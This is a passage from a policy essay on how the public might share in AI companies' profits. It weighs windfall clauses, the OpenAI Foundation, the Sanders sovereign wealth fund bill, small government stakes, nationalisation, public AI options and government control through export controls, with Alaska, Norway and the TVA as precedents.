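A windfall clause might never pay out, because the firm controls much of what counts as its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the simplest ways of avoiding payment. The contract can count subsidiaries' profits, so moving income between them achieves nothing. Delaware law bars a company from paying dividends out of money it owes to others. Selling a valuable AI system to a firm that hasn't signed a clause doesn't avoid payment either, because the sale price counts as profit.

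Reinvestment is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer has $1.2 trillion left after its other costs and spends $1.1 trillion of it on research. Its $100 billion profit is below 0.1% of gross world product, so it owes nothing, without having cheated. The research may also make it far more powerful. A company trying to outgrow the world economy would reinvest nearly everything and could become enormous before it paid anything.

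O'Keefe and colleagues suggest two improvements to windfall clauses. Payments could depend on a firm's market value, which rises when investors expect its research to pay off, though the firm might then owe money in a year without profits. Or the firm could promise shares instead of cash, so that the recipient also gains from reinvested profits. OpenAI's foundation holds a stake of this kind, and governments could require companies to hand over shares.

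Boards can also undo promises. OpenAI dropped its profit cap after six years, as the company's value was growing quickly. A contract with an outside distributor would be harder to cancel, because the distributor could sue. But OpenAI's nonprofit was also a separate legal entity with a claim on the excess profits, and its board unanimously approved the exchange. The distributor therefore has to be independent of the firm, and ideally unable to waive its rights without permission from a court or government. Even these protections might not be enough against a company with trillions of dollars, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge could gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

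The foundation also has power because it chooses who benefits. Its first big commitment is $25 billion for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). A cure for a common disease could easily help people more than a small cheque would, but a translator who has lost work to AI has no right to any of the money and no vote on how to spend it. Weissman compares the foundation to a corporate charity that serves the company's interests. That comparison only partly fits the $25 billion, because work on AI safety could make OpenAI's products more acceptable but medical research does little for its sales.

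A generous promise may also weaken the case for taxing AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues count this as a benefit to firms, which could expect gentler treatment from governments. But to the extent that a clause replaces a tax, the public gains no income and loses the right to decide how the money is spent. American companies can also deduct some charitable gifts from taxable income, so the government would bear part of the cost.

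The most serious limitation of these promises is that a developer can use its power long before it pays out any profit. It decides which companies get its best models, which products to build and how much computing to buy, and its suppliers and customers have to adapt. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worry that concentrated wealth would bring political influence. A payment at the end of the year reduces the shareholders' wealth but leaves those decisions in place and the same people in charge.

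### What the public would receive

These promises could provide a lot of income in the extreme outcomes that antitrust law is least able to deal with. But the illustrative clause would pay each person in the world only $117 a year if a firm earned 5% of gross world product, and the OpenAI Foundation's entire holdings would cover a single payment of about $20 per person. If the clause's money went only to the poorest tenth of the world, each of them would get about $1,170 a year, enough to transform many lives but not to replace a salary in a rich country.

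None of the promises gives the public a right to use AI. OpenAI's company must let the foundation use its models and research without charge, and the foundation could pass some of the benefit on to hospitals or schools. Money from a windfall clause could pay for subscriptions, but the developer would still choose what to sell and to whom.

The public has an indirect say at best. A trustee or foundation director can object on the public's behalf, but the public doesn't choose either. Legally, the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity, and they are represented by Delaware's attorney general, whom only Delaware's voters elect.

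## Public ownership

Members of the public can't enforce most of the promises that AI developers have made. But a government that owned shares in an AI company would have a legal right to part of its profits, and perhaps voting rights as well.

### Four proposals under one name

"Public ownership" can mean at least four things. A government fund can hold shares for the income and leave decisions to the company's managers, as most pension funds do. A government can hold shares and use the voting rights to choose directors or block a merger. It can nationalise a company, which means taking all of it and appointing the people who run it. Or it can leave private companies alone and create a public option, a service it supplies alongside theirs, as a town library lends books that shops also sell.

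Non-voting shares in OpenAI would earn the public money but give it no influence over the company, while a public chatbot would give people access to AI without taking anything from OpenAI's shareholders. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight.

### Half of every large AI company

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most ambitious American proposal, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would require companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI to pay a tax in shares. AI revenue includes revenue from AI data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, so the tax would reach Nvidia as well as the frontier developers. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment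 fund owned by a government.

Companies would create new shares for the fund. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a centre-right research group, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that would issue another 100 to the Treasury. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The company would issue new shares in every class, so a founder with special voting shares couldn't outvote the fund.

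The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares. Suppose a developer worth $900 billion raises $100 billion, giving the new investors 10% of the company. It would also have to issue the fund enough shares to keep its stake at 50%. The earlier private owners' stake would fall from 50% to 40%, compared with 45% if the fund received no new shares. Frontier developers raise money often, so this would be a heavy cost.

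A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission would also place representatives on each company's board to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at shareholders' expense. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any measure that needed a majority, but it would need some votes from other shareholders to pass one.

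Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. SpaceX would have to separate its rockets from its AI models, and Google its search engine from Gemini. AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so, so 90 days looks unrealistic.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. Funding the payments from dividends would be difficult, because the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, with half going to their other shareholders. Nvidia earns about $260 billion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI lose money. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference,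 but it would gradually lose its votes.

Nobody would have a right to the $1,000 either, because Congress would decide how to use each year's payout and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. The senator's office adds that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses rather than the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if their price halved, the payout would halve too.

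Opponents also question whether the tax is legal. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without fair payment, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, argues that calling the transfer a tax doesn't solve this problem. Congress has broad powers to tax, so a court would have to decide whether those powers extend to taking half of a company's shares.

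The bill has little chance of passing soon. BillTrack50 (2026) lists only one sponsor, and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though a senator could reintroduce it.

### Smaller stakes

Some AI developers also support public funds, though not on this scale. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman has suggested each leading AI company give the government 5% of its shares. OpenAI was worth roughly $540 billion at the end of 2025, so 5% would have been about $27 billion,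 or a one-time payment of about $80 per American.

Altman says he wants Americans to share in AI's gains. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that Altman may also want to win over the public or the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want protection against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Both explanations could be true, and a 5% stake would be a small price for that protection.

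President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that a stake would be almost "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2026). His officials disagree about what to do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers to use them for Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children (Fortune, 2026). The R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI* says the administration is moving to take 5% of the company, and warns of cronyism.

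The government already owns parts of many other companies. In 2025 it demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for grants, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what it had cost, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with it on most matters. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts stakes in 40 companies by November and sees them as bids for control rather than rescues. Trump called for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but none exists, so the government has no mechanism for paying citizens a share of the gain on Intel.

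### What a dividend would be worth

The value of a public stake depends heavily on competition. In Goldstein and Salib's four-company scenario, each company earns $100 billion a year at a 1% profit margin, and would earn $1.5 trillion at 15% and $3 trillion at 30%. The table shows how much each person would receive a year, based on today's populations, if the companies paid out all their profits.

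| Profit per company | 50% stake, shared among Americans | 5% stake, shared among Americans | 50% stake, shared worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $590 | $59 | $24 |
| $1.5 trillion | $8,800 | $880 | $360 |
| $3 trillion | $17,600 | $1,760 | $720 |

A large public stake is therefore most useful if competition fails. At a 1% margin, people would gain much more from cheap AI than from a dividend of $590 each. At a 30% margin, a family of four would receive about $70,000 a year, enough to live on without a job. Part of this would return money the family had spent on higher prices, both to the AI companies and to every business that used their AI.

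### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982 from a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The fund has over $89 billion, but the payments are modest and vary a lot, from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Paying $1,000 to each of about 740,000 residents costs less than 1% of the fund. The state withdraws about 5% of the fund a year and spends most of that on ordinary public services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to save money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. A federal AI dividend might be just as easy to cut.

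Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but makes no direct payments to them. The government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, through the national budget. The finance ministry sets the rules, and the central bank invests the money in thousands of foreign companies. The fund may hold no more than 10% of the votes in most of them, so it can influence a company but not run it.

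Neither fund is a close model for the Sanders bill. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, points out that Alaska and Norway invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders replies that AI is also a public resource, because developers trained it on the writing, code and conversations of millions of people. That is a good argument for sharing the profits, but it doesn't show that half is the right amount, since AI also depends on chips, electricity and researchers' work.

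Tech Policy Press describes a milder arrangement in which governments would receive small non-voting stakes in developers, or rights to buy shares later, in return for public computing, defence contracts or energy support.

A profits tax could raise the same income without the government owning any shares. Norway collects much of its oil money by taxing oil companies' profits at 78%. If AI companies paid out everything they earned, a 50% profits tax would bring in as much as a 50% stake. But the tax would collect nothing from a developer that spent all its income on research, while shares in that developer would rise in value. Shares can also fall. When Nvidia's market value dropped by more than $400 billion in November 2026, a fund that owned half the company would have lost more than $200 billion.

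### What governments do with their votes

Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive research group, defend public equity mainly as a way to strengthen democracy. They think the central question is whether the public will have a meaningful say as a few companies remake work and public debate. They criticise the Trump administration for making its deals with little or no public discussion, but not for owning shares. In their view, public stakes in companies such as Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel have helped limit offshoring.

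The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls government equity stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable" in *The Corner Newsletter* (2026). The institute wants governments to restrain large technology companies, so sympathy for their shareholders doesn't explain its opposition.

Volkswagen gives each side some support. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes, and a special law lets it block major decisions. Together with workers' representatives, it has helped protect German factories. But politicians from Lower Saxony also sat on the supervisory board while Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. A public director can oppose a factory closure that everyone knows about, but may not notice what engineers have put in the software. Outside testers are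 more likely than a public director to discover that an AI model is dangerous.

The commission in the Sanders bill would also have to choose between its five goals. Delaying a model for more tests might improve public safety but threaten a developer's solvency. Wilkins and Tucker are right that such choices are political. Publishing the commission's votes every quarter would at least let people see how it made those choices.

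### Taking over the whole company

Some writers want the government to own AI companies outright. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few oligarchs. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a more limited proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If investors abandoned the two companies, the government would turn their research teams into national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would own the data centres and run them like water or electricity utilities.

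Nationalising an AI developer would be most expensive when its power was greatest. Anthropic was worth between $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading, so buying it then would have cost about $4,000 to $5,000 per American. Buying it after a crash might cost very little, but a company that investors have abandoned is unlikely to be on its way to dominating the economy.

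Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that taxpayers would pay for a failed investment, and that somebody would buy the useful parts anyway. Others didn't trust the current administration to run AI for the public's benefit. Schneier and Sanders rule out generous payments to executives and investors, but they rely on Congress for democratic oversight and say little about what would happen if Congress failed to provide it.

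Critics also doubt that state-owned companies innovate. The R Street Institute argues that partial state ownership leads companies to protect their existing revenue, and uses Airbus, which European governments helped to found in the early 1970s, as its main example. Airbus is a strange choice, because it has delivered more airliners than Boeing, its private American rival, every year since 2019. The example suggests that a state-backed company can catch up with a leader, although Airbus needed decades of government loans to do so.

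### Public power

The United States tried a public option for electricity on a large scale. In 1933, Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams and sold their power, mainly through city utilities and cooperatives. By 1940, households in its area paid roughly half the national average price. President Franklin Roosevelt called public power a yardstick for judging private companies' rates. The companies objected that the comparison was unfair because the TVA paid no federal income tax and could borrow cheaply. The objection was reasonable, but some of the companies also cut their rates.

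The Tennessee Valley Authority supplied cheap power but gave local people little say. Its reservoirs displaced more than 15,000 families, and the president chose its directors.

Only about one American farm in ten had electricity in the mid-1930s, because private utilities saw little profit in building long lines to scattered customers. The Rural Electrification Administration, which Roosevelt created in 1935, made low-interest loans to cooperatives, whose members owned the lines. By the mid-1950s, more than nine farms in ten had power. Members shared any surplus and had one vote each, although few vote in cooperative elections today.

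Public AI services already exist on a small scale. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI laboratories, and that several countries let people use AI models on national supercomputers. For the United States, *After the AI Crash* (2026) recommends building a public cloud from data centres left stranded by a crash.

A public laboratory could probably afford to follow the leaders. The American government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development. Research computing at the frontier might cost $14 billion a year, or 7% of that. Staying eight months behind would cost less, with a training run at about $1.9 billion, or under $6 per American. If anyone could download the model, it would hold down private developers' prices, as other open-weight models do. But the laboratory would need more money to run the model for people who couldn't run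 it themselves.

### Control without ownership

A government can control an AI company without owning shares in it. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the American government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

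These powers work much faster than antitrust law and more directly than a shareholder vote. They also show that the fourth premise of the case for extreme concentration, that no state takes the developer's power away, can fail while the developer is still ahead, since Anthropic had to withdraw some of the best models in the world.

But officials can control AI without giving the public a say. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. People outside the government therefore can't easily check whether officials treat all developers alike, or whether they withhold models for reasons other than safety. A law that set out the tests and required officials to publish their reasons would give the public more influence than a secret process, without public ownership.

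### When the owner is also the regulator

A government with shares in AI companies would gain from their monopoly profits. In the four-company scenario, new competition that cut margins from 30% to 1% would reduce the income from a 50% stake by $5.8 trillion a year. Officials would be tempted to protect that income by blocking imports of foreign models, favouring companies the government part-owns when awarding contracts, or dropping an antitrust case. DeHaven similarly questions whether the government could stay neutral, since it also buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies.

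Public owners have made such choices before. In 1939, the TVA bought out the largest private electricity company in Tennessee, and a 1992 law exempts it from having to carry rivals' power to customers in its area. In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the ethical rules that had made its fund sell some companies' shares. The finance minister had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell large technology companies, which had become an important source of the fund's returns.

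The Sanders bill might also reduce competition directly. A start-up that crossed the $200 million threshold would have to give the fund half its shares, so investors would be less willing to back challengers. American Action Forum adds that public representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating their behaviour, but a regulator would struggle to tell coordination from seven commissioners voting the same way for the same reasons.

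Public ownership could also concentrate power in the state. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns that the government would become part owner of companies that influence what Americans read and believe. The Sanders bill limits each party to four of the seven commissioners and lets the president remove them only for misconduct or failure to do their jobs. But every nominee would come from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader or the speaker of the House. A party that controlled the presidency and both chambers could choose all seven, including those who nominally belong to the other party.

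Legal protections may not be enough either. Trump dismissed three TVA directors in 2025, and for months the board had too few members to make major decisions. The TVA's law gives directors less protection than the bill would give commissioners, but the Supreme Court has previously struck down limits on a president's power to dismiss officials. A fund without voting rights would be less attractive to a president who wanted to control AI. Similarly, a public option carries less risk than nationalisation because people who distrust the government's model can use another.

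### People in other countries

The Sanders bill rests on the idea that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, but it would pay only people in the United States, who make up about 4% of the world's population. It would also make some foreigners poorer. Nvidia is among the Norwegian fund's largest holdings, and issuing new shares to the American government would halve the fund's stake in the company.

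Other governments have fewer options because most leading developers are American. They can tax AI companies' local sales or buy shares, although poor countries have little money to invest. Export controls can also cut off their access to models, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Countries could train a model together, which would cost each of 20 countries $95 million for a $1.9 billion training run, but they would still need to buy chips from abroad. Any country could also use an American public model if the US government let people everywhere download it, so a public option could help foreigners more than an American dividend would.

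### Income, access and votes

Of the responses to concentration, a large public stake in AI companies could provide the most income if those companies became enormously profitable. That income would be most reliable if the stake were held in a fund whose rules fixed the payout, because politicians would otherwise decide the dividend, as they do in Alaska and would under the Sanders bill. A 5% stake would pay too little to replace lost wages, even at a 30% profit margin.

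Unlike shares, a public option can give people access to AI, especially those whom private developers have little reason to serve, much as rural cooperatives served farmers. Nationalised companies could also offer everyone their best models, but the government could just as easily reserve those models for its armed forces and intelligence agencies.

Public ownership gives people a say only if they can influence whoever casts the public's votes. Voters could punish a president for a commission's decisions, but they would be judging hundreds of other issues at the same election. A cooperative that buys computing and models from others gives its members more direct influence over its own decisions. It could bargain over prices and choose which AI its members use, but it would have no vote on what the frontier developers build.
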